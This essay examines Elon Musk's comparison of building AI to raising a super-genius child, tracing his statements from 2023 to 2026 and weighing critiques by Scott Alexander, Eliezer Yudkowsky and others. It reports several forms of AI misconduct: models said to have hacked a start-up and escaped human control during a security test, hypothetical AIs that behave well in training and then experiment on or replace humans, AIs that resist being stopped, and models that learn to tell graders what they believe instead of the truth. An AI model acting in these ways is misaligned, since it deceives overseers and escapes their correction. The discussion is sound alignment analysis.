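# Elon Musk's analogy of building AI as raising a super-genius child

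## What has Musk said about AI as a super-genius child?

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, likes to compare building advanced AI to raising a super-genius child. In his analogy, the parents will eventually be unable to control the child, so the values they give it while it is young matter most. The best-known wording comes from 9 July 2025, when he presented xAI's model Grok 4 in a livestream. Tangermann, a reporter for the technology site Futurism, quoted him as calling AI a "super genius child that will ultimately outsmart you". Musk added that you can still "instill the right values" and encourage it to be "truthful, honorable".

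Musk launched xAI in July 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe", according to the announcement quoted in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'* (Pastis, 2023). The company has since merged with X (formerly Twitter) and then with SpaceX. Its X account is now named SpaceXAI, which appears even on the old launch post embedded in BGR's *Musk Unveils 'PhD-Level' Grok 4 AI Following Nazi Chatbot Uproar*. Grok is both the company's chatbot and the family of models behind it. Grok 4 accepts both text and images and runs the chatbot inside X, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

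### How a model comes to behave as it does

The child in the analogy stands for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Musk also talks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as smart as a human. The analogy is almost entirely about alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the goals and values its makers intend, roughly as a parent might raise a daughter who grows up to tell the truth because she cares about it. Control means being able to stop, correct or overrule the system whatever its goals, as a parent can carry a screaming toddler out of a shop.

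In pre-training, one of the stages in which developers shape a model, the model processes a huge body of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely next time. In a 2023 talk, which Readwise has a transcript of, Musk illustrated a weakness of this method by saying that a model trained on writing from an age when almost everyone thought the sun went round the earth will repeat that belief.

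Developers later fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples, or on people's feedback about its answers, until it behaves more as they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training strengthens those that scored highly. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether a sum is correct. *Solace*, an essay on superintelligence and goodness, describes the three stages as absorbing language, learning rules and adapting to contexts. The balance between the stages varies from model to model. Fortune (2025) described xAI as moving from next-token prediction in Grok 2 to pre-training in Grok 3 and then to reasoning in Grok 4. Next-token prediction and pre-training are the same process, but the move to reasoning was a real change, since models learn to reason at length mostly through reinforcement learning.

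The system prompt, by contrast, is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives a finished model before the user's message. It doesn't change the model's internal numbers. An operator can rewrite it in minutes, and the effects can be large. A line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims apparently set off Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 (Israel Hayom, 2025). Musk doesn't say in any of the statements that follow which of these steps he counts as the upbringing.

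### From "growing" an AI to raising a child

Musk's earlier analogies for AI did not give humans the role of raising it. In 2014 he spoke of summoning a demon. In March 2015, on Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast, he suggested that people might at best end up as the machines' pet Labradors. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, reminded him of the Labradors in an interview published on 23 July 2026, and he answered that Labradors are pretty happy creatures in his experience. *イーロン・マスク インタビュー(全文)* (futurexlab, 2026) is a full Japanese translation of the interview.

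By the summer of 2023, Musk was describing AI as something to grow. On 12 July, the day xAI launched, he told the congressmen Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher on Twitter Spaces, the network's live audio service, that he would pause advanced AI if he could. Since that did not seem realistic, he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way", NBC San Diego reported. Two days later, in a Spaces talk with xAI's founding team, he argued that the safest AI would be one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking", Fortune (2023) reported.

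In the Readwise transcript of that second talk, Musk says that "growing" an AI is the right way to put it, and later adds that "it is very dangerous to grow an AI and teach it to lie". He also compares a model's training data to a person's reading, saying that both models and people learn more from a little good material than from a lot of "drivel". He does not compare the AI to a child, however. His language could equally describe a plant or a pupil, and the only thing he calls "embryonic" is the company. There is no known public statement from 2023 in which Musk compares AI to a child.

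Musk introduced the super-genius child on 19 March 2024, speaking by video at the Abundance Summit, an event run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He said that growing an AGI is almost like raising a kid, but one who is a super genius with godlike intelligence, and that it matters how you raise it. His practical advice was not to force the AI to lie. *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*, a summary of the conversation, describes this as the core of his thinking on safety. It also includes his example of the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew after being made to deceive them, which he had already used in the 2023 talk.

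At the Grok 4 livestream, Musk presented the model as "the smartest AI in the world", according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). The event took place a day after the antisemitic posts, which Engadget noted he did not mention on air. Reports differ slightly on the values he named. In TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New 'Superhuman' Grok 4 AI Update*, the most important thing is for any AI to be truth-seeking, and the right values are being truthful and honourable. TRT World's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4* lists usefulness, common sense and honour as values "you'd want to instill in a child", though Musk conceded during the same event that Grok 4 sometimes lacked common sense.

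On Diamandis's podcast in January 2026, Musk named truth, curiosity and beauty as the three things that matter in an AI. "Truth will prevent AI from going insane", he says in the transcript in StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, and a sense of beauty should lead to a great future. He doesn't describe a parent passing on these values in that passage.

The firmest record of the analogy is Musk's sworn testimony, given in court with reporters present. Musk co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and later sued it for abandoning its non-profit mission. He was the first witness, on 28 April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he compared the arrival of machines much smarter than people to having a "very smart child". When the child grows up "you can't control that child", he testified, but you can instill honesty, integrity and being good. He said outright that control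 ends, which he had only hinted at in the livestream.

A longer version circulated online in the same month, but it deserves more caution. In it, Musk says that people are creating superintelligence whether they like it or not, that nobody can control a child who will be far cleverer than they are, and that good values are therefore the only thing a parent can provide. Smith's paraphrase on the site Aigazine lists these values as honesty, productivity and concern for human welfare, while other copies list charity, good character and a sense of purpose. A caption in *我们必须赢下AI，但别想着控制它，要像教育孩子一样*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, makes much the same point, that people should shape AI as they would educate a child and not try to control it.

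Neither Smith nor Wallstreetcn names an occasion or a recording, and the English copies in quotation marks read as though Musk's words were translated into Chinese and back. The original has not been found. The quote may be a loose retelling of the testimony, though the values in it are different and no copy mentions a trial. It seems at least as likely to be from an older interview that was recirculated. Either way, the quote is fair evidence that Musk has said something similar, but it is unreliable for his exact wording.

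In his July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, Musk used the reasoning of the child analogy but didn't mention a child when discussing AI. According to the English transcript by Cockatoo, a transcription service, he said it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he would be controlling "super genius AI" vastly smarter than himself, but that people can and should try to make sure it has good values. A little earlier, he had told Minton Beddoes that no analogy or metaphor could convey the size of the change ahead.

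### What stays fixed and what moves

| Date | Setting | Values named | Is control said to be impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 July 2023 | Twitter Spaces talks ("growing" an AI, no child) | Curiosity, truth-seeking | No |
| 19 March 2024 | Abundance Summit | Truthfulness | Not in the reported words |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 livestream | Truthfulness, honour; in one account also usefulness and common sense | Only hinted at: the child "will ultimately outsmart you" |
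| 28 April 2026 | Testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI* | Honesty, integrity, being good | Yes, once the child has grown up |
| April 2026 | Longer version, original untraced | Honesty, with charity, purpose, productivity or concern for people, depending on the copy | Yes |
| 23 July 2026 | *Economist* interview ("super genius AI", no child) | Good values, care for humanity, truth-seeking, curiosity | Yes, in effect |

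In every version of the analogy, the child becomes smarter than the parent, and its upbringing affects what it then does. Musk also always expects AI to overtake humans soon, though his predicted dates have moved later. In July 2023, he guessed that AGI would arrive in 2029. At the Abundance Summit, he gave even odds that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025, and expected it to surpass all humans combined by 2029 or 2030. In court in April 2026, he said AI could be "smarter than any human" as soon as the following year. Three months later, he predicted that it would surpass humanity's combined intelligence in about five years.

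The list of values is much less consistent. It always includes some form of truthfulness, but Musk conflates honesty, which is saying what you believe, with truth-seeking, which is working to find out whether your beliefs are correct. A truth-seeking child may or may not report what it finds. Musk named both traits in the livestream. His testimony, as reported, included honesty and integrity but not truth-seeking or curiosity, which was half of his list in 2023.

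Musk's references to honour, integrity and being good are more recent. In the July 2023 talk, he was reluctant to specify values like these. He warned that trying to program a certain morality into an AI might produce its opposite, which was one of his reasons for preferring curiosity and truth. Perhaps he sees a difference between programming a morality and bringing someone up in one, which the child analogy would naturally express, but he has not drawn that distinction in any of these statements.

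Musk has also grown more doubtful that AI can be controlled. In 2023 he wanted a regulator to act as referee, and he insisted that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, must have a local off switch that no update from the internet could disable. By 2026 he was saying that the child, once grown, can't be controlled.

### The 10–20% estimate

Musk's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe has changed much less than his wording. At the Abundance Summit he put it at 10–20%, saying he agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes bad'* that Musk repeated the range in October 2024 at an investment conference in Riyadh, while raising billions for xAI. According to Minton Beddoes, he used it again in 2025 on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast.

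Musk has been less consistent about what the probability refers to. In Riyadh it was the chance that AI "goes bad", and on Cruz's podcast it was the much more specific chance that killer robots annihilate humanity. Asked on that podcast for a time frame, he said five to ten years. He has shown no calculation behind the probability, which he borrowed in part from Hinton, and it is best read as a rough statement of how worried he is.

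Read that way, the 10–20% risk estimate fits both the hope and the worry Musk expresses when he tells the story of the child. He said at the livestream that AI would "most likely" turn out well, which is consistent with an 80–90% chance of a good outcome. When he told the court about the very smart child, he also warned that day that AI "could kill us all", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026).

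Minton Beddoes asked him in July 2026 whether the range still held. He replied that everyone dies in the long run, and talked about the heat death of the universe. She then asked whether he would board a rocket that had a 10–20% chance of blowing up. He said he would, and added that if nobody can stop AI, people can only make the bad outcomes less likely. He also told her that people probably should not press a stop button even if one existed, although in 2023 he had told the two congressmen that he would press pause if he could.

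## Would truthfulness and curiosity make an uncontrollable AI safe?

Musk has never laid out his reasoning as a formal argument, but what he says about the super-genius child comes down to four steps:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people.
2. People will therefore be unable to control it.
3. Its makers can still give it values before that happens.
4. The values that matter most are truth-seeking and curiosity.

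If all four hold, people can lose control of AI and still expect it to treat them well. Even if training can install a chosen value, which is an empirical question, the argument still requires that people are bound to lose control and that truth-seeking and curiosity are enough to protect them afterwards.

### From chess to everything

Musk uses the chess program Stockfish to illustrate how far he expects AI to surpass humans. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said that a copy running on a phone could probably beat the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, and that AI would reach the same level at writing software and then at everything else. He said AI was already better than at least 90% of professional software engineers.

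He went further in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, held on 6 August 2026 and released on 20 October. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that he talked of digital intelligence adding up to a million times biological intelligence. The Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published a longer but still abridged version, though its wording is so polished that only the sense is reliable.

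Musk's argument depends only on AI eventually becoming far more intelligent than humans. The lack of a unit for adding up intelligence in this way doesn't weaken it much, and neither does the fact that he has missed predicted dates before. The date affects how long the makers have to prepare.

Stockfish is a weaker example of how people could lose control of an AI. It can beat anyone at chess, but the phone's owner can close the app. The program has no goals beyond the game and no way to act on the world, so its skill gives it no power over the person it beats. For people to lose control of a more intelligent AI, it must also have aims that conflict with theirs and some means of pursuing them.

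AI agents, which run software and use the internet by themselves, are closer to that than a chess program is. The day after Musk recorded his *Economist* interview, OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). Those models were well short of superintelligence, so the incident is evidence that control can fail earlier than Musk's argument requires, but it doesn't show that control must fail permanently.

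### The chimpanzee comparison

In the interview with The Economist, Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control. If AI is further ahead of humans than humans are of chimpanzees, he said, it's hard to imagine "that the chimpanzees would be in charge".

Musk drew some comfort from the same comparison when he spoke with Isaacson. He reasoned that people don't manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and a superintelligence may have just as little interest in ruling people. He returned to the idea in an interview with *Tablet* magazine, released on 1 December 2026. In Huxiu's Chinese version, he says that a superintelligence would see nations' alliances and wars as something to take notes on, much as people see rival groups of chimpanzees.

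Musk had once used other primates as a warning. In an earlier interview, quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he said that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat", which is why so few gorillas and chimpanzees remain. The history of chimpanzees fits this earlier warning better. Humans cleared the forests for land and timber, without ever setting out to rule chimpanzees, and for decades also kept them in laboratories for medical research. An AI could do similar damage without wanting to dominate anyone.

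As an argument that control is impossible, the comparison overlooks the important fact that chimpanzees did not build humans. AI developers can choose what an AI will want and test it before releasing it, and Musk relies on that advantage when he discusses values.

Musk also has practical proposals that assume control is still useful. He told Minton Beddoes that rival companies, including Chinese ones, should get a week or two to test each new frontier model before its release. If they find a danger and the developer ignores it, they should alert the American or Chinese government, which could then limit the release. So he expects checks to work for a while before they eventually fail. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't help estimate how long they will work, which is a separate question from whether they will fail.

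### Why build it first?

In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. That day, Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. He also reportedly said that AI models were sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did (Pearl, 2026, *Not 'Used to Losing'*). Pearl was relaying The Information's account, which comes from five anonymous insiders.

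In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, published on the site Futurism, Landymore (2026) objected to the "therefore", asking why it matters whether Musk builds AI first if nobody will be able to control it. Landymore compared this to expecting a nuclear armageddon whatever happens, and so deciding to build the biggest bomb before anyone else.

One reply, based on the child analogy, is that parents can't control a grown child but do get to raise it. Similarly, the company that first builds superintelligence would choose the AI's initial values. On this view, the coming loss of control is a reason to hurry, because choosing those values is the last choice any human gets to make.

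Musk does not make this reply in the published accounts of the Cursor meeting. According to Landymore, he didn't even coherently argue that only his company could be trusted to build AI safely. These accounts are second-hand, so he may have said more.

He came closer with Isaacson, about nine days earlier. According to Huxiu, he said that no individual could stop the race, that he would rather take part than watch, and that taking part might give him some way to correct the technology's course. In the *Tablet* interview he gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI. He said that Google then had most of the world's AI talent, computing power and money, and that its co-founder Larry Page did not seem to care whether humans survived. He also said Page had called him a speciesist for siding with humanity.

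In both cases, Musk thinks it matters what the builders care about. That gives him reasons to be one of the builders, but they justify trying to be first only if the first superintelligence would shut out later ones, or at least outrank them, and if SpaceX would choose better values than whichever company would otherwise have won.

Musk's own remarks make that last condition hard to defend. He told The Economist that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was in the lead, and that nobody he had met there had set off his "evil detector". He also conceded that he had unintentionally accelerated AI by founding OpenAI, some of whose staff left to start Anthropic. Another competitor may also speed up AI, leaving less time to work out what values an AI should have.

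Musk says he has decided to "look on the bright side". This choice "conveniently serves his own interests", as The Economist put it in *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, but he could still be right.

### HAL 9000 and the danger of lying

Musk's main argument for truth comes from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer, has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the purpose of the mission from them. In Musk's telling, HAL obeys both orders by killing the crew and delivering their bodies.

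He sees the same danger in training. He told Isaacson that developers who force a model to accept two contradictory statements as true drive it towards a kind of madness, and that its behaviour may become extreme and unpredictable. In Huxiu's version, the lesson is never to force an AI to lie.

This confuses contradictory beliefs with badly chosen orders. HAL's two orders don't contradict each other, since HAL could carry out both. HAL isn't confused about the facts either, since it knows where the ship is going, why, and who is on board. The problem is that its orders, as Musk describes them, don't tell it to value the crew's lives for their own sake. Dropping the secrecy order would have saved this crew, but a different pair of orders could easily have led HAL to kill another crew.

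Contradictory beliefs are a different problem. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a machine that worked out every consequence of contradictory beliefs would accept every statement, true or false. Language models don't work like that. They learn from text full of contradictions, and as a result they usually give inconsistent answers.

A simpler reason not to train an AI to lie is that people can only correct a system if they can find out what it is doing, and a system with practice at deceiving them is harder to check. This is a good reason, but it matters most while people still have some control over the system.

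### Does knowing the truth make an AI care?

An AI that seeks the truth and tells it might still not care about people. A doctor and a poisoner can know the same facts about arsenic, and the poisoner can be candid about them. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume made the general point that no one can work out what to want from facts alone.

Some philosophers disagree. They think there are moral truths, and that anyone who really understands them will feel moved to act on them. If they're right, a truth-seeking superintelligence might discover that it ought to be kind. Musk doesn't argue for this view in any of these statements, and philosophers have not settled the question.

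Truth-seeking could still play a smaller part in making an AI good. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a reply to the plan Musk announced when he launched xAI. People who believed in kindness and freedom but also accepted slavery were eventually able to notice the contradiction and give up slavery. Alexander would like AI to be capable of that kind of moral reasoning one day. But it worked because those people already had mostly good principles. Someone who valued neither kindness nor freedom could have kept slaves without contradicting their own values.

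### Would a curious AI keep humanity around?

Musk relies on curiosity to give an AI a motive for preserving humanity. In July 2023 he said that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and added that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". He still holds this view. He told Isaacson that a curious AI would find a human civilisation spread over several planets far more worth studying than a dead universe. He also applied the idea to the possibility that our universe is a simulation, reasoning that whoever runs simulations would presumably shut down the dull ones first.

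Alexander's short reply is that many researchers are interested in fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. It might also study both, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group.

Some invented numbers show where the argument goes wrong. Suppose an AI always brings about whichever future it finds most interesting, and scores three of them like this:

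| Future | How interesting the AI finds it |
|---|---|
| No humans | 1 |
| Humans left alone | 10 |
| Humans experimented on | 12 |

Musk is right that a world with humans left alone is far more interesting than a world without them. But an AI that no one controls would still decide whether to leave people alone or experiment on them. To show that curiosity would make it safe, Musk would have to show that leaving people alone is more interesting than every other future the AI could bring about, and he has only compared it with a world without people.

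One could dispute the 12 on the grounds that field biologists learn things from wild animals that they would never see in a laboratory, and that interfering with people might spoil whatever makes them interesting. That may well be true for some questions, but a superintelligence could leave most people alone and experiment on the rest, as human scientists do with other species.

The scores could also change. Alexander points out that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. If the score for leaving people alone fell from 10 to 3 as the AI learned what it wanted to know, even a mildly interesting use for the Earth's atoms that scored 4 would beat it.

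An AI also might not find the same things interesting as people do. By some mathematical definitions of complexity, random noise is more complex than a human being, and Alexander imagines an AI that behaves well in training and later replaces people with noise. He calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but he objects to making it the whole plan.

### "Whose morality?"

In 2023 Musk raised two objections to the obvious alternative, which is to make the AI care about people directly. He said that anyone who tries to program morality has "to ask whose morality". His other objection was what AI researchers call the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. A model that has learned what good behaviour is has also learned what its opposite is, and Musk worried that it might switch to the opposite.

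Alexander partly sympathized with the first objection. He found it creepy to build one person's or one culture's morality into an AI, and worried that it could stop moral progress. He found the second much less convincing. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard to be anti-Nazi, he wrote, and he had never seen it flip into praising Hitler. If flipping were a real danger, a curious AI could flip too, and come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

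Choosing curiosity doesn't avoid the question of whose morality to use, either. Ranking an interesting world above a kind one is itself a moral choice, and Musk would be making it for everybody. Alexander objects that Musk could never reverse that choice once he had built an AI that was curious but not obedient. Alexander suggests building AI that follows orders instead. Musk could order such an AI to be as curious as possible, and if it started vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop and it would.

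Alexander also sees practical advantages in obedient models. Companies can practise on them while they are still too weak to do much harm, and can later ask a slightly superhuman one to help with alignment. A maximally curious AI might choose to study insects instead, if it found them more interesting.

Musk's argument assumes that the makers of a superintelligence can give it lasting values beforehand, so they could also try to make it willing to stop when told. Musk could answer that nobody will be giving orders to a superintelligence, but that is true of one that doesn't want to take them. He could also doubt that a willingness to stop would last, but if values given early on don't last, neither will truth-seeking and curiosity.

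To answer this objection, Musk would need to show that obedience is harder to make last than curiosity. He could argue that an AI with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being interrupted, but he hasn't done so in these interviews. That argument would also apply to an AI bent on understanding the universe, which would have a reason to resist anyone who told it to stop.

Obedience has its own risk, because someone has to decide whose orders the AI follows instead of whose morality, and whoever commands an obedient superintelligence would be enormously powerful. Alexander gives Musk credit for not wanting to be a dictator, and himself hopes that many people will have AIs that follow different orders, with governments holding one another in check much as they do now. He doesn't show that this would happen, but he thinks it a better bet than fixing a single goal for the whole future.

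### Beauty, care and freedom

By 2026 Musk was naming other values as well. In January he listed beauty with truth and curiosity, but beauty does little to protect people, since something can be beautiful without anyone living there, as Saturn's rings are.

Care for humanity is much more relevant to safety. Musk told The Economist in July that people should try to make sure AI "cares about humanity" and wants them "to be happy and prosper". In the invented example, suppose the AI also takes off 100 points for harming people. The experiments' score drops from 12 to −88, and the AI leaves people alone. But the protection then comes entirely from care, and Musk doesn't seem to see it that way. He immediately went on to say that truth-seeking and curiosity were the most important things for AI safety, and that an AI with both would "foster humanity". He seems to expect care to follow from them,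 which the fruit-fly example puts in doubt.

Freedom is the most promising value to add to truthfulness and curiosity. In the *Tablet* interview, as Huxiu reports it, Musk said people should defend freedom of action, thought and speech, and advancement on merit, then find a way to instil these values in AI. He recalled a proposal from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico many years earlier, which he still thinks is good, to give AI the goal of maximising the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, letting people do what they want so long as they don't harm others.

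An empty world would score zero on that measure, and a world where humans were kept as laboratory animals would score very low. The goal might even restore some control, because being able to switch off an AI is also a freedom.

A total can rise while some people lose out, so an AI might confine a few million people if that gave everyone else more room. It's also unclear how much freedom Musk expects people to have. His favourite picture of the future comes from Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly intelligent machines called Minds look after humans and provide everything they need. Minton Beddoes objected that the humans in those books have minimal agency compared with the Minds, and Musk replied that they have it "in their small way".

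Musk acknowledged in the *Tablet* interview that the values he wants to instil are not common around the world. In 2023 he criticised OpenAI for teaching its models that "this is good, and that's not good". An AI raised to value free speech and merit would also be taught what is good, with Musk choosing the values.

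## Is training a model like raising a child?

An AI's makers can choose good values and still fail to instill them in the AI. The third step of Musk's argument assumes they will succeed, and the child analogy makes this sound likely, since most parents raise reasonably decent people. How well the analogy supports this assumption depends on how closely training a model resembles raising a child.

### Turing's child machine

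The comparison is much older than Musk's version. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested that people might write a program to imitate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, so he said little about whether it would become morally good.

Turing traced an adult mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". But the experimenter would also build one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again, which parents can't do with a child. The experimenter's choices would play the role that natural selection played in human evolution.

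Turing also thought that rewards and punishments could only be part of the teaching, because they carry little information. If each one is a plain yes or no, a thousand of them carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary computer text, which is about one sentence. He joked that a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He therefore proposed giving the teacher a language as well.

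Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws* how Anthropic trains Claude with a 20,000-word constitution that describes the model's intended values and character. (Amanda Askell leads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality.) Such a document can convey far more than a thousand rewards, though a model can learn what values it describes without coming to act on them.

### What a child is born with

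Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thinks people who want to raise an AI forget how much a child brings to its own upbringing. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, written well before today's chatbots, describes a science-fiction captain who finds an alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids. The captain pries a lever off the bridge and fits it to his own ship, expecting it to work the same way there. Yudkowsky argues that a parent's kindness is like that lever, because its effect depends on machinery inside the child.

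Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather because they inherit both the instructions for making fur and a way of sensing the cold. This takes more built-in machinery than growing a coat regardless of the weather. In the same way, humans probably inherited a tendency to return kindness for kindness because it benefited their ancestors. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would still want to make them after being raised by loving parents. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky accepted that a grown AI would depend on its environment, but only in the ways its design allowed.

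Language models weaken this argument somewhat. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI whose responses programmers would have to write line by line. A pre-trained model has no inherited instincts, but it has learned from vast numbers of human accounts of gratitude, guilt and promises kept, so kind treatment may well trigger some response in it. However, it has also learned how con men respond to kindness. A model can predict a grateful person's next words without being grateful, and developers still have to use later training to select one character from the many it can imitate.

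*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* later discussed whether an AI could internalise morality as most children do. Yudkowsky still thought that nothing like today's methods would produce that result. He estimated that only about 7.5 of the human genome's 750 megabytes wire the brain, assuming that 90% of the genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest deals with wiring. Those genetic instructions evolved over a very long time, and each childhood builds on them. Training a neural network has to do the work of both evolution and childhood in a single process.

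In the comments under *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, some readers replied that AI does have an equivalent of the 7.5 megabytes, in the code where engineers specify the network's structure, how it learns and what it is rewarded for. On that view, AI research plays the part of evolution, much as Turing proposed. But engineers can't code whatever produces kindness until someone knows how it works, and Yudkowsky had said that nobody can yet explain how the genome builds empathy.

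One commenter read behavioural genetics as showing that ordinary differences in parenting have almost no effect on what children are like as adults. A parent can withhold dessert but can't decide what a child enjoys, and a child who enjoys defiance may get that private reward hundreds of times a day. AI developers write the reward themselves, so if the commenter is right, they have more influence over a model than parents have over a child. But the analogy is reassuring because human parents have a good record, and on the commenter's view they owe much of that record to their children's genes.

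### Values from the first token

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for taking the analogy literally. Developers usually make a model capable first and work on its values afterwards, which Aydin and colleagues compare to putting lipstick on a pig. They want to build values into the pre-training text from the first token.

In one proposal, existing chatbots would rewrite the pre-training text as one person's experience. The model would get an account of someone reading *Moby Dick* instead of the bare text. A lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Developers normally shuffle pre-training text, but here the model would read it in order, from simple to difficult, as a child does. Simple definitions of honesty would come early, then historical cases of corruption, and finally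 hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. The hope is that the model's skills and values would then be hard to separate.

Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, and they concede that the method may not solve alignment by itself. The method could plausibly make a decent character the model's default, since the model would have spent its whole training predicting what a decent person says next. It is an open question whether that default would survive long reinforcement learning. The model would also pick up any flaws in the values of the chatbots that rewrote its training text.

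Strangers wrote most of what a model learns from, so if pre-training text is an upbringing, many people take part in it. Musk, however, talks as though the company that builds the model were the parent. Marginal Revolution's *How to talk to the AIs* (2025) compares Yudkowsky to a parent who regularly tells a child that it will become a mass murderer. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, agrees that AI is more like a child to raise than an enemy to contain, but argues that the book is wrong about who the parents are.

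### Which kind of parent?

Musk also doesn't say what kind of parenting he has in mind. In *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, Croeser and Eckersley (2019) complained that AI researchers who borrow from child development rarely ask what kind they mean. They say conservative parents steer a child with discipline or carefully chosen rewards, while radical parents try to nurture a child who may turn out very different from them. By that standard, reinforcement learning is an extremely conservative upbringing. Musk's version mixes the two, since the parents choose the values but accept that the child will eventually make its own decisions.

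The psychologist Alison Gopnik has also urged alignment researchers to learn from people who care for children. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) describes how that could work. Developers would begin with strong guidance, then let the AI make its own decisions in a few limited areas, and extend its freedom through negotiation as it proved cooperative. In Musk's analogy the parents lose control because the child outgrows them, whereas Mossakowski and Grass want developers to give up control in stages, starting while the AI is still weak enough that mistakes can be repaired.

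They predict that an AI raised this way would deceive people less and exploit its rewards less. So far their evidence is a single system called Cade, built on Claude, which emailed them after they posted an earlier version of their paper. Over about three months, Cade's operator went from approving everything it did in the outside world to checking the results afterwards. Cade's log lists seven occasions when Claude's training pulled it away from positions it had written down, and it noticed and resisted only one at the time. The operator confirmed how the system works, but the log is Cade's account of itself.

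A plan like this works only if good behaviour under supervision predicts good behaviour without it. We can expect some connection in children, because a small child depends on its parents for food and comfort, usually cares what they think, and may go on caring after leaving home. A model depends on its developer even more, but training doesn't work through that dependence. The training program changes the model's internal numbers whether or not anything in the model cares about approval.

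Another difference is that a child remains the same person after learning a lesson, whereas retraining a model may discard what the earlier version had learned, as Croeser and Eckersley point out. Mossakowski and Grass suggest giving AI agents a memory that carries over from one update to the next. Without something like that, a developer may have to teach each new model honesty again.

### What a reward teaches

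Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and thought there were probably a great many ways to do so. Alexander showed why that matters for values in his Astral Codex Ten reply to Musk's plan. Suppose Musk rewards an AI whenever it acts curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test. It may have learned to care about discovery, or to want to know where every atom in the solar system is. Both goals produce the same expeditions. But once the AI is powerful enough, the second could lead it to destroy the solar system, because it is much easier to know everything about an empty one.

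Training a model to be honest has the same problem. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers and gets 50 wrong. A model that always tells the truth earns 950 points, while one that says whatever the grader believes earns 1,000, so training favours the second model. With a perfect grader, both models would earn 1,000, so training still wouldn't favour the truthful one.

A model needs skill to tell the grader what the grader believes, though. A weaker model might correctly spot 30 of the grader's 50 mistakes but wrongly suspect a mistake in 40 other answers. It would gain 30 points and lose 40, leaving it with 940. That is ten fewer than if it had told the truth, so training favours honesty at that stage.

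Alexander suggested to Yudkowsky that children might learn not to steal in a similar way. A five-year-old who tries to steal cookies gets caught even when he thinks he won't, so he settles on "never steal" and doesn't reconsider when he is old enough to get away with it. Yudkowsky replied that humans have too many instincts about cheating for this to be the real explanation, but conceded that a child could learn this way never to press a certain red button. Early honesty might last if models learned this way, but it would fade if they kept adjusting as they got better at predicting the grader.

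### Does a model play to its grader?

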